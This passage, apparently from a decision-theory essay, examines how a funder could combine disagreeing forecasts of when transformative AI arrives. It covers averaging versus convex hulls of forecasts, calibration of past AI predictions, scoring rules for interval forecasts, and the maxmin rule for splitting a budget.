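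Different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. If one event cannot happen without another, nobody can consistently think the first more likely than the second. So when one forecaster expects a harder event sooner than another expects an easier one, they must disagree about dates. Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity by itself. Passing would take at least as much ability as the panel's definition requires, yet he expects it by about 2029, and the median panelist thinks AGI unlikely by then. The panel also requires a product on sale, a limit on cost and the agreement of most panelists, but these conditions would have to delay the panel's date by a decade or more to explain the gap.

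Forecasters also disagree when they all answer the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from the uncertainty that each expert reported. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Even the AI Futures forecasters, who share a definition and a model, disagreed in April, when Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

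The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts medians is harder to classify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably also do every occupation. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large, and suggests that the definitions and wording explain part of it. If a change in wording can move the answers this far, many respondents may have no settled distribution to report. That would be better evidence for imprecise belief than any disagreement between people, because two people can disagree sharply while each has an exact probability.

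### Averages and the convex hull

Suppose three forecasters have agreed on a definition and give early arrival probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. These numbers are stipulated, like the values in the two-programme example. The simplest way to combine them is a linear average. If forecaster *i* gives the probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is

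p = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

A geometric average multiplies the probabilities together instead, after raising each to the power of its weight. It does the same for the probabilities of late arrival, and then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1:

p = Π *pᵢ*^*wᵢ* / (Π *pᵢ*^*wᵢ* + Π (1 − *pᵢ*)^*wᵢ*)

The funder can also decline to choose weights and keep every weighted linear average of the forecasts. This set is the convex hull of the forecasts. For a single event, it is the interval from the lowest forecast to the highest.

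Now suppose a fourth forecaster gives early arrival a probability of 0.01. With equal weights, the methods give these results:

| Method | Three forecasters | Four forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear average | 0.467 | 0.353 |
| Geometric average | 0.455 | 0.217 |
| Convex hull | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.01 to 0.7 |

The switching point is 0.375. A funder who uses the linear average moves the whole budget from AI preparedness to the long-horizon programme after hearing the fourth forecaster. Equal weighting gives that forecaster a weight of 25%, but any weight above about 20% causes the switch. With the geometric average, about 7.5% is enough, because that method responds strongly to probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster who gave early arrival a probability of exactly 0 would force the geometric average to 0, regardless of the other forecasts.

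The funder who uses the hull could not rank the programmes before hearing the fourth forecaster and still cannot. But adding that forecaster reduces the lower probability from 0.2 to 0.01, whatever weight the funder would give that forecast. The lowest expected value of a unit of preparedness therefore falls from 3.6 to 2.08, which matters if the funder's decision rule depends on the worst case.

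### The argument against averaging

Nobody in the example believes that the probability is 0.467. Averaging can lead a funder to buy something that none of the forecasters would buy. Suppose there are only the forecasters at 0.2 and 0.7, and a third programme is worth 5.8 per unit regardless of when transformative AI arrives. The forecaster at 0.2 prefers the long-horizon programme, at 6.4, and the forecaster at 0.7 prefers preparedness, at 7.6. At the average of 0.45, these programmes are worth only 4.4 and 5.6, so the averaging funder buys the third one. A funder who doesn't know which forecaster to believe may be right to hedge in this way, and the hull also contains 0.45.

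A more serious objection is that averaging can destroy judgements that the forecasters share. In the earlier pandemic example, one forecaster gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average probability of early AI is 1/2, but it rises to 5/9 if the pandemic happens and falls to 4/9 if it does not. A funder with a switching point of 0.45 would therefore move the whole budget on learning that there had been no pandemic, although both forecasters consider this irrelevant to AI.

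The philosophers Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018), make this an argument for sets. They think that when equally qualified people disagree, the resolution should stay within the range of their views and preserve any judgement of irrelevance they all accept. They argue that standard methods that return a single distribution fail to preserve such judgements. In the example, a set can preserve the judgement: if the funder keeps the hull of the two forecasts, the probability of early AI runs from 1/3 to 2/3 both before and after any news about a pandemic. Some averages inside the set do treat the pandemic as evidence, but the set's upper and lower probabilities do not change.

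Defenders of averaging can explain the dependence, however. If the pandemic happens, the funder has reason to give more weight to the forecaster who thought it likely, and that forecaster also thought early AI likely. This makes sense only if skill at forecasting pandemics carries over to AI. Otherwise the funder has learned nothing about AI, and the dependence is only a by-product of averaging.

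Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana give a more general argument in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). They show that the hull meets several conditions that the usual averages cannot jointly meet except in trivial cases. One condition is that the result should not depend on whether the funder combines the forecasts before or after everyone learns the same evidence. The linear average fails this condition. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if arrival is early. The forecasters at 0.2 and 0.7 move to 0.33 and 0.82, which average to 0.58. If the funder averages first, the combined forecast starts at 0.45 and moves to 0.62.

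The geometric average passes that test, but its result depends on how the funder divides time into periods. For the invented early and late forecasters from the first section, a geometric average over their three periods gives 0.444 for arrival by 2035. If the funder first merges the two later periods, the average gives 0.433, although neither forecaster has changed their mind. The hull gives 0.2 to 0.7 in both cases, and updating its members gives the same range as updating the forecasters.

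### Weights for expertise and shared evidence

The usual reply is that a funder should take into account what it knows about the forecasters. Some have better track records, some know more about AI, and some have copied their views from others. The funder can use these facts to weight the forecasts, then average them into a single distribution that it has reasons to hold. If the forecasters are equally qualified, as in the cases Elkin and Wheeler discuss, equal weights seem a natural choice.

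The hull doesn't reflect how many independent forecasters support each probability, which anyone would want to take into account. A hundred independent forecasters at 0.7 and one at 0.2 produce the same interval as a single forecaster at each. This is an advantage only when the extra forecasters add no new information. If two colleagues of the 0.7 forecaster repeat that figure, the equally weighted average rises from 0.467 for the original three forecasters to 0.56 for all five, while the hull does not change. Sarma and colleagues think such correlated errors are a real risk, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

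The hull can also be too narrow. Suppose two forecasters both started at 0.5, and each found separate evidence that moved them to 0.7. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, which gives a probability of about 0.84. The linear average, the geometric average and the hull all give 0.7. Staying within the range of expert views is therefore good advice only when the experts are interpreting roughly the same evidence.

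Weighting forecasters by their expertise would settle much of this if anyone knew how to set the weights. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, but Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much each kind of expertise should count for AGI. Records on shorter questions offer some help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress more than AI experts did. Discussion does not seem to be enough to resolve the disagreement. In a forecasting tournament that Sarma and colleagues describe, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate.

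For the funder with four forecasts, the choice of programme depends on whether the newcomer's weight is above or below 20%. It is hard to see what evidence would justify 15% over 25%. But the funder can reasonably reject a weight of 90%, which the convex hull of the forecasts also includes.

### Asking how much the forecasters know

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He discusses the chance of an AI catastrophe rather than the date of transformative AI, but on both questions experts disagree and have little evidence.

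He imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the unseen faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. For this die, Belief and Plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set that allows every way of filling in the unseen faces.

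Lohn records an expert's position as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance. A probability of 0.25 could therefore come from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

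The funder would also benefit from asking the same question about the fourth forecaster. A probability of 0.01 for early arrival could come from [0.01, 0.99, 0] or from [0.001, 0.099, 0.9]. In the first case, the forecaster claims overwhelming evidence against early arrival. In the second, the Plausibility of early arrival is 0.901, so the forecaster hardly contradicts the other three, and the funder would have little reason to extend the interval down to 0.01.

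Combining experts' views is less straightforward. Lohn considers one expert who is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If neither has evidence against a catastrophe and both are ignorant about the rest, their positions are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], where the three numbers are the weights for a catastrophe, against it, and on ignorance. If their evidence is independent, the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1.

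If they instead put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, their positions are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

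The same pair of headline figures can therefore lead to a Belief of 0.32, 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the method. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability, since combining conflicting experts can make that reading invalid. Under Dempster's rule, for instance, both numbers are 0.042, which neither expert gave as a probability. A funder who used them in a decision rule for credal sets could be relying on an interval that excludes the probabilities of every expert they had consulted.

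Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which applies the geometric average to each of the three numbers, for experts who have read the same evidence but interpreted it differently. This case seems closer to that of AI forecasters, since most of them read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. However, logarithmic pooling averages ignorance like the other two numbers, and it still needs a weight for each expert.

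### Who may be left out

A hull of all published opinion would be useless. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would require ten steps in software, hardware and politics. They estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, at between 16% and 95%, and multiplied the estimates to get a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043. Other researchers think AGI already exists. An interval that included both views would run from almost 0 to 1, as Greenblatt feared.

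Requiring everyone to forecast the same event is a fair way to remove some of these extremes. Someone can believe AGI exists today without believing AI has already changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The 2023 estimate is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its demanding definition is quite close to that of transformative AI.

Leaving out the 0.4% forecast because it is too low would be circular, since a funder could then shape the set to suit any view they already held. They would do better to examine the calculation, which multiplies ten probabilities and is very sensitive to each of them. If every step had a probability of 0.6, the total would be 0.6%, while 0.8 would give 11% and 0.9 would give 35%. The estimates for later steps should also assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, in which case AI has presumably advanced quickly and attracted a lot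 of money. A funder who thinks the estimates don't allow enough for this has a reason to give the forecast less weight, but rarely a reason to give it none.

Automatically dropping the highest and lowest forecasts would avoid such judgements. In the example, this would leave 0.2 and 0.5, removing the 0.7 forecast as well, although nobody had found anything wrong with it. A lone forecaster who turned out to be right would also never influence the funder.

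Limiting the weights seems better than removing an extreme forecaster or keeping them with no limit. If the forecaster at 0.01 can have at most 10% of the weight, the lowest probability in the set is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.181, instead of 0.01. Choosing the limit still takes judgement, but a small error in it moves the endpoint only slightly. In a full hull, admitting or excluding one person can move an endpoint by 0.19.

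The funder can also limit the weights on the other three forecasters. Suppose the funder gives the fourth between 5% and 25% of the weight, and divides the rest among the others so that each gets between 20% and 50% of it. The probability of early arrival then lies between about 0.30 and 0.51. That interval still includes the switching point, so the funder's beliefs do not settle the choice, but it is less than a third as long as the hull.

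Disagreement among forecasters justifies a set only as wide as the funder's doubt about how much weight to give each forecaster. If the funder had good grounds for a particular weighting, a weighted average would be enough, however far apart the forecasters were. A set made only of published forecasts and their averages leaves out any answer outside the range of those forecasts. It can protect a funder against trusting the wrong forecaster, but not against a mistake that all the forecasters share.

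## Does the poor record of AI forecasts justify a set?

If all forecasters share a mistake, no way of combining their views will reveal it, but checking their past forecasts against what happened might. People have tried to predict the future of AI since the 1950s, often badly. A funder could take this as a reason to distrust any single probability and adopt a credal set instead. Whether it is a good reason depends on what went wrong, because some errors have a simpler remedy than a set.

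### What calibration measures

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about half of the events they give a 50% chance should happen. Forecasters can be biased in a known direction, so that only 30% of those events happen. They can also give intervals that are too narrow, so that their 80% intervals contain the right answer only half the time. Giving answers that change with the wording of a question is a different kind of fault, because it can be detected before any of the events happen. If someone gives two different median dates for what is logically one event, at least one must be wrong.

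A poor score doesn't by itself show any of these faults. The Brier score, a common measure, is a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and *x*² if it does not, where *x* is the forecast. Someone who gives 0.5 to every toss of a fair coin gets 0.25 each time, and nobody could expect to do better. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) notes the same problem with diseases that do not present clearly, since many honest probabilities for them are near 0.5. AI forecasts might likewise score badly just because AI is hard to predict.

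It also takes many events to detect a bias. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 50% chance, three or fewer will happen 17% of the time. For 15 or fewer out of 50, the figure is about 0.3%. AI milestones are not independent, because one slow year for the field can make many forecasts miss together, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

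A survey can test a group's forecasts on only as many events as it asks about, however many people answer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, with 164 complete responses. To check how well the respondents could forecast, the survey included only four questions about near-future events, such as whether self-driving cars of a given standard would be available by the end of 2019.

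### What the record contains

The largest wording effect comes from the AI Impacts surveys. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the researchers in the 2016 round worded a question about all tasks and a question about all jobs to be logically equivalent, but the median answers were 45 years for tasks and 120 years for jobs. The gap remained in the December 2024 round.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task | Machines do every job | Gap |
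| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 round also used two question formats. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The two groups' forecasts seemed to differ, but it was unclear which format produced more accurate answers, so the effect of the format is hard to correct for.

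Some changes of wording matter less. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent thought AI could do 40% of the tasks people are paid for within five years and 60% within ten, which implies 50% in about seven and a half years. When respondents were asked instead when AI would have an even chance of being able to do half of all tasks, the median answer was ten years. The median rose from 25 years for 90% of tasks to 50 years for 99%, but those are different events, so the difference is not a fault in the forecasts. It may help explain the AI Impacts gap, if the word "job" makes people think of the last few tasks that are hardest to automate.

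Revisions to a forecast are weaker evidence of error than they look. The AI Impacts median date for AI being able to do every task was 2047 in one round and 2042 in a later one. Metaculus medians moved later between 2025 and 2026, while the AI Futures forecasters moved theirs earlier in April 2026. A calibrated forecaster expects to change their mind but cannot predict in which direction, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. Revisions would therefore show a fault only if they drifted predictably. The AI Impacts medians have moved earlier since 2016, which looks a little like predictable drift, but the Metaculus revisions went the other way.

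Events have settled some shorter-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert underestimated recent progress on AI benchmarks, standard tests of what the systems can do. The AI Futures Project graded the early predictions of *AI 2027* and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. These errors give a funder a reason to move the panel's dates earlier and the scenario's dates later. Both corrections would bring the forecasts closer together, so a funder who took both records into account could end up with a narrower set.

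Older forecasts are mainly of historical interest. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 17% said 20 years, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. Most people would say the 20- and 50-year dates both passed without such a system. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

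Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They asked respondents for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, but that doesn't count against a group that gave it a 10% chance by then.

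Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague studied past predictions of AI more systematically. Müller and Bostrom cite them for the view that such predictions are often inaccurate, and add that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts are poor. If AI had the same small chance of arriving every year, an excellent forecaster would give the same waiting time every year until it arrived.

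Nobody has scored a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, except to note that some early dates have passed. Its arrival will settle thousands of forecasts at once, but all of them will be scored against that one event.

### Correcting a known fault

A funder who knows that a forecaster is biased should correct for the bias. Suppose the funder in the two-programme example relies on a forecaster who gives early arrival a probability of 0.5, but over many comparable questions, events to which this forecaster gave 50% happened 30% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are stipulated.) The funder should then use 0.3, which reverses the choice. At 0.5, preparedness is worth 6 per unit and the long-horizon programme 4, while at 0.3 they are worth 4.4 and 5.6. The forecaster's record is poor, but the funder can still use the forecasts because their errors are consistent.

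Intervals that are too narrow can be corrected in a similar way. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster has a median arrival date of the end of 2038 and an 80% interval from the end of 2032 to the end of 2050, or 6 to 24 years ahead. If such intervals have contained the truth only half the time, the funder should treat this one as a 50% interval. If the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, its standard deviation must grow by a factor of 1.9, and the new 80% interval runs from about 2030 to 2071. The probability of arrival by the end of 2035 rises from 0.30 to 0.39, which is above the switching point of 0.375, so the funder chooses a different programme. The funder still has a single distribution, though a much wider one.

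Wording effects are harder to correct because nobody knows which wording gives the better answer, and they do give some support for a range. But the funder need not share the respondents' confusion. The funder could treat the two medians as unreliable measurements, average them, and allow for a large error. To reject the average, the funder would need to doubt any particular way of weighing the answers, as well as the respondents themselves.

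### Does the correction carry over?

The correction from 0.5 to 0.3 came from questions that had already been settled, which were presumably about narrower and nearer events. The forecaster may make the same mistake about transformative AI, or the mistake may be peculiar to short-range questions. Let *t* be the share of the correction that carries over. The corrected probability is then

p = 0.5 − 0.2*t*

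If the funder can say only that *t* is between 0 and 1, the probability of early arrival is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. That range includes the switching point, which is at *t* = 0.625. The imprecision comes from doubt about whether the record is relevant, not from the record being poor, since an excellent record on benchmarks would raise the same doubt.

Limiting *t* to the range from 0 to 1 is an assumption. If the forecaster is too hasty about benchmarks but too cautious about transformative AI, *t* is negative and the probability is above 0.5. If the forecaster is hastier about distant events than near ones, *t* is above 1.

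Following Lewis's proposal to weight the members of a set, one could reply by putting a distribution over *t* too. Since *p* is linear in *t*, only the average value of *t* matters for this year's decision. If that average is 0.5, the probability is 0.4 and the budget goes to preparedness. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* reports a similar result from 1989 by the statisticians David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen, about networks of linked probabilities of the kind used in medical diagnosis. They showed that when the probabilities in a network are themselves uncertain, one should ignore this uncertainty in processing the case at hand and use the mean of each.

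The arithmetic is right, but the reply is that nothing constrains the average value of *t*. A forecaster who says 50% too often will eventually see the results and can adjust. A funder gets no such feedback on whether the average should be 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.38 and favours preparedness, or 0.65, which gives 0.37 and favours the long-horizon programme.

I would put the rejoinder more weakly than that.

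A funder can get some idea of *t* by checking how far corrections carry over between questions that have already been settled, such as from one-year to five-year forecasts. The experts surveyed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities.

The same work gives a reason to expect that this check will not extend to transformative AI. It describes most past attempts to forecast AI as not very effective, with one exception. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They could do this because chess has a widely accepted rating scale that covers both people and machines. General machine intelligence has no such scale,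 so the success of the chess forecast is weak evidence about forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, as are failed forecasts for other narrow tasks.

So the reply holds only for the uncertainty about *t* that settled questions cannot reduce. If the available checks narrowed *t* to between 0.7 and 1, the probability would be between 0.3 and 0.36, and the funder could choose the long-horizon programme even though the probability was still imprecise.

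### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest interval

Paying forecasters according to a score is one way to discipline their numbers. The Brier score works well for precise forecasts. If a forecaster's honest probability is *p* and they report *x*, their expected penalty is

p(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when *x* = *p*, so the honest report is the only one that minimises the expected penalty. A score with this property is called strictly proper. A funder who wants intervals would like a score that is strictly proper for intervals too.

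Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, started with a version of the Brier score that uses the more favourable end of an interval. The penalty for an interval from *a* to *b* is (1 − *b*)² if the event happens and *a*² if it does not. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore always gets a perfect score, so they tried adding the interval's length to the penalty. The penalty for reporting 0.25 to 0.75 is then 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whether or not the event happens, while the penalty for reporting exactly 0.5 is 1/4. A forecaster whose honest interval is 0.25 to 0.75 therefore does better by pretending to have a precise probability.

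Reducing the penalty for length does not solve the problem. Suppose that penalty is a quarter of the length. Among intervals centred on 0.5, the one from 0.25 to 0.75 has the lowest total penalty, 0.1875, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.4 to 0.6 would get 0.21, so they would do better to exaggerate their ignorance. Changing the penalty for length changes which length is best, but the best length still does not depend on what the forecaster believes.

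Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that every score has this kind of problem if its penalties are single real numbers that vary continuously with the report. Each report gets one penalty if the event happens and one if it does not. If no report is to be at least as good as another in both cases, a lower penalty in one case must come with a higher penalty in the other, so all the pairs of penalties must lie on one falling curve. Precise forecasts fit on such a curve because each is a single number. Intervals can vary at both ends, so a continuous score can fit them all on the curve only by giving some different intervals identical penalties.

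The philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, turned this into a problem for anyone who thinks that rational beliefs are those that aim at accuracy. They list six conditions that cannot all hold:

- Beliefs can be sets of probabilities.
- Inaccuracy is a single non-negative number.
- It depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens.
- Similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
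- If a belief is rational from someone's point of view, so is any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- A rational person regards only their own belief as rational.

Giving up continuity does not help, because the measure would then have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the last condition, so that a rational person regards their own belief as rational but may regard other beliefs as rational too. This removes the contradiction, but with a few further conditions that seem hard to reject, every set gets exactly the same score as some precise probability within its range. If that probability is always the midpoint, a funder with an interval from 0.3 to 0.5 is exactly as accurate as one who says 0.4, and total ignorance is as accurate as a confident 0.5.

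The philosopher James Joyce, who defends both accuracy as a standard for belief and imprecise belief, would deny that a set of probabilities has a single degree of inaccuracy. If transformative AI arrives early, the Brier penalties for probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 range from 0.49 down to 0.25, and the precise forecast of 0.4 gets 0.36. If it does not arrive early, they range from 0.09 up to 0.25, and the precise forecast gets 0.16. These ranges seem to describe the interval faithfully, but the funder cannot tell from them whether the interval did better than 0.4.

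Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) concludes that, given some plausible constraints on measuring accuracy, people who base rationality on accuracy must reject any requirement to have imprecise beliefs. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, however, argues that some accuracy measures do recommend imprecision when combined with some decision rules. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree with Schoenfield that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a set, but they don't think this refutes imprecision, because its defenders usually appeal to the quality of the evidence. A funder can use that defence if they adopt a set because they don't know how far a correction for past errors applies to new forecasts, but not if they adopt it because past forecasts scored badly and they expect the set to score better.

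### Ways round the obstacle

The impossibility result assumes a single penalty, but Seidenfeld and colleagues found that two separate penalties can work, one depending only on the lower end of the interval and the other only on the upper end. For a reported lower end *x*, the penalty is (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and 1 + *x*² if it does not, so the expected penalty is 1 + *x*² − 2*xp*, where *p* is the probability of the event. This is highest at the smallest *p* in the forecaster's set, so a forecaster who judges reports by their worst expected penalty does best by reporting that *p*. A mirror-image penalty elicits the upper end.

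Adding the two scores brings the problem back, since the interval from 0 to 1 then gets 2 and a precise 0.5 gets 1.5. The forecaster must instead compare forecasts by one score and use the other only to break ties. This is mathematically sound, but it is hard to see how a funder could pay a forecaster this way, because any exchange rate between the scores combines them into a single number again.

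*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses a random weighting instead. The funder tells the forecaster in advance that it will combine the reported distributions into one using a randomly drawn weighting, act on the result, and pay the forecaster a share of the value. Since any weighting might be drawn, the forecaster needs to report the whole set correctly. The method depends on the forecaster judging their own prospects with the weighting the funder draws, which someone with truly imprecise beliefs might refuse to do. It would also fail in the two-programme example if the payment depended only on the programme chosen, because a forecaster who believed 0.5 would lose nothing by reporting 0.7.

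Another approach is to keep an ordinary score and ask which precise forecasts someone would be willing to submit. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer depends on the forecaster's decision rule. If the forecaster accepts any forecast that is best under at least one distribution in their set, the acceptable forecasts match the set exactly. If the forecaster uses maximality, which rules out a forecast only when a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set, the acceptable forecasts form the smallest closed interval containing the set.

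A forecast from someone who follows maxmin expected utility is much less informative. Under the Brier score, they submit 0.5 if it lies in their set, and otherwise the point in the set nearest to 0.5. Forecasters with intervals from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.2 to 0.7 would therefore both submit 0.5. A different strictly proper score can change the answer, so the number they submit may depend more on the scoring rule than on their beliefs about AI.

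### Checking a set against events

A funder can test interval forecasts against what happens, even without a score that rewards honesty. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a group of interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that happen is at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events the interval 0.3 to 0.5, the forecasts are calibrated if 30 to 50 of the events happen, but not if 70 do.

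The interval from 0 to 1 always passes the calibration test, so a funder has to consider the length of intervals as well as their calibration. If two forecasters pass on the same questions, the one with shorter intervals is more useful. But if the one with shorter intervals narrowly fails, the test doesn't settle how much extra error to accept in exchange for shorter intervals.

The test can also pass a bad forecaster if it pools events with very different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives five events a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and none happens, and gives five others between 0.1 and 0.2, and all happen. The lower probabilities add up to 4.5 and the upper ones to 5.5, and five events happened, so the forecaster passes even though every forecast pointed the wrong way. The funder should therefore apply the test separately to events with similar forecasts, but this leaves fewer events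 in each group, so a good forecaster is more likely to fail by chance. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 0.4, a forecaster who gives them all 0.3 to 0.5 passes only about two-thirds of the time.

The test is useless for a single event. The number of events that happen is either 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the interval fails whether or not transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. The funder can only test the method that produced the interval, by applying it to many nearer milestones, and must then judge again how far the results apply to transformative AI.

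## What do maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule tell a funder to do?

A funder who has settled on a credal set still has to spend the budget. In the two-programme example the set contains every probability of early arrival from 0.2 to 0.7, and the funder can divide the money in any proportion. Let *x* be the share that goes to AI preparedness, with the rest going to the long-horizon programme. Each unit of budget then produces 10*x* if arrival is early and 2*x* + 8(1 − *x*), or 8 − 6*x*, if it is late. At a probability *p* of early arrival, its expected value is

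V(*x*, *p*) = 10*xp* + (8 − 6*x*)(1 − *p*) = 8 − 8*p* + (16*p* − 6)*x*

A funder with a precise probability puts everything into one programme, and which one depends on whether that probability is above or below 0.375. At exactly 0.375 every division is worth 5, so this funder never gains by splitting the money. A funder with a credal set can gain by splitting, and the best split depends on the decision rule.

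### Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility ranks each division by its lowest expected value across the credal set *P*, and picks the division for which that lowest value is highest:

choose *x* to maximise min { V(*x*, *p*) : *p* in *P* }

| Share to preparedness | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.4 (at *p* = 0.7) | 6.4 (at *p* = 0.2) |
| 0.25 | 3.7 (at *p* = 0.7) | 5.7 (at *p* = 0.2) |
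| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 4.3 (at *p* = 0.2) | 6.3 (at *p* = 0.7) |
| 1 | 3.6 (at *p* = 0.2) | 7.6 (at *p* = 0.7) |

If less than half the budget goes to preparedness, early arrival is the worse case, so the lowest value comes from *p* = 0.7 and equals 2.4 + 5.2*x*. If more than half does, late arrival is the worse case, and the lowest value is 6.4 − 2.8*x*. The lowest value therefore peaks at 5 when *x* = 0.5, so the maxmin funder splits the budget evenly. An even split produces 5 whether arrival is early or late, so the guarantee holds even if the right probability lies outside the set.

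Gilboa and Schmeidler give the standard defence of the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They list conditions on a person's preferences and prove that anyone who meets them ranks options by lowest expected utility. Ordinary expected utility shares several of these conditions. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. An option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. Small changes in the mixture of two options do not cause sudden jumps in preference. The two distinctive conditions, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, both concern mixtures.

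A mixture of two options is a lottery between them. With linear returns, splitting a budget has the same expected value in each state as a lottery for the whole budget, so we can treat a split as a mixture here. Under certainty independence, a person who prefers *f* to *g* keeps that preference after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an option whose value is certain. Ordinary expected utility is stricter, because it requires the person to keep the preference after mixing both with any option.

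A third programme, which produces 3.7 per unit whatever the arrival date, shows the difference. A maxmin funder who had to put everything into either this programme or preparedness would choose this one, because preparedness could be worth as little as 3.6. Now suppose that half the money must go to something worth a certain 4. The lowest values become 3.85 with the third programme and 3.8 with preparedness, so the ranking stays the same, as certainty independence requires. But if that half must go to the long-horizon programme instead, the ranking reverses, because half preparedness and half long-horizon is worth 5, while half the third programme and half long-horizon could be worth as little as 3.05.

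This reversal cannot happen under expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger condition ignores hedging. The long-horizon programme does well when preparedness does badly, so it is worth more alongside preparedness than alongside something that needs no hedge.

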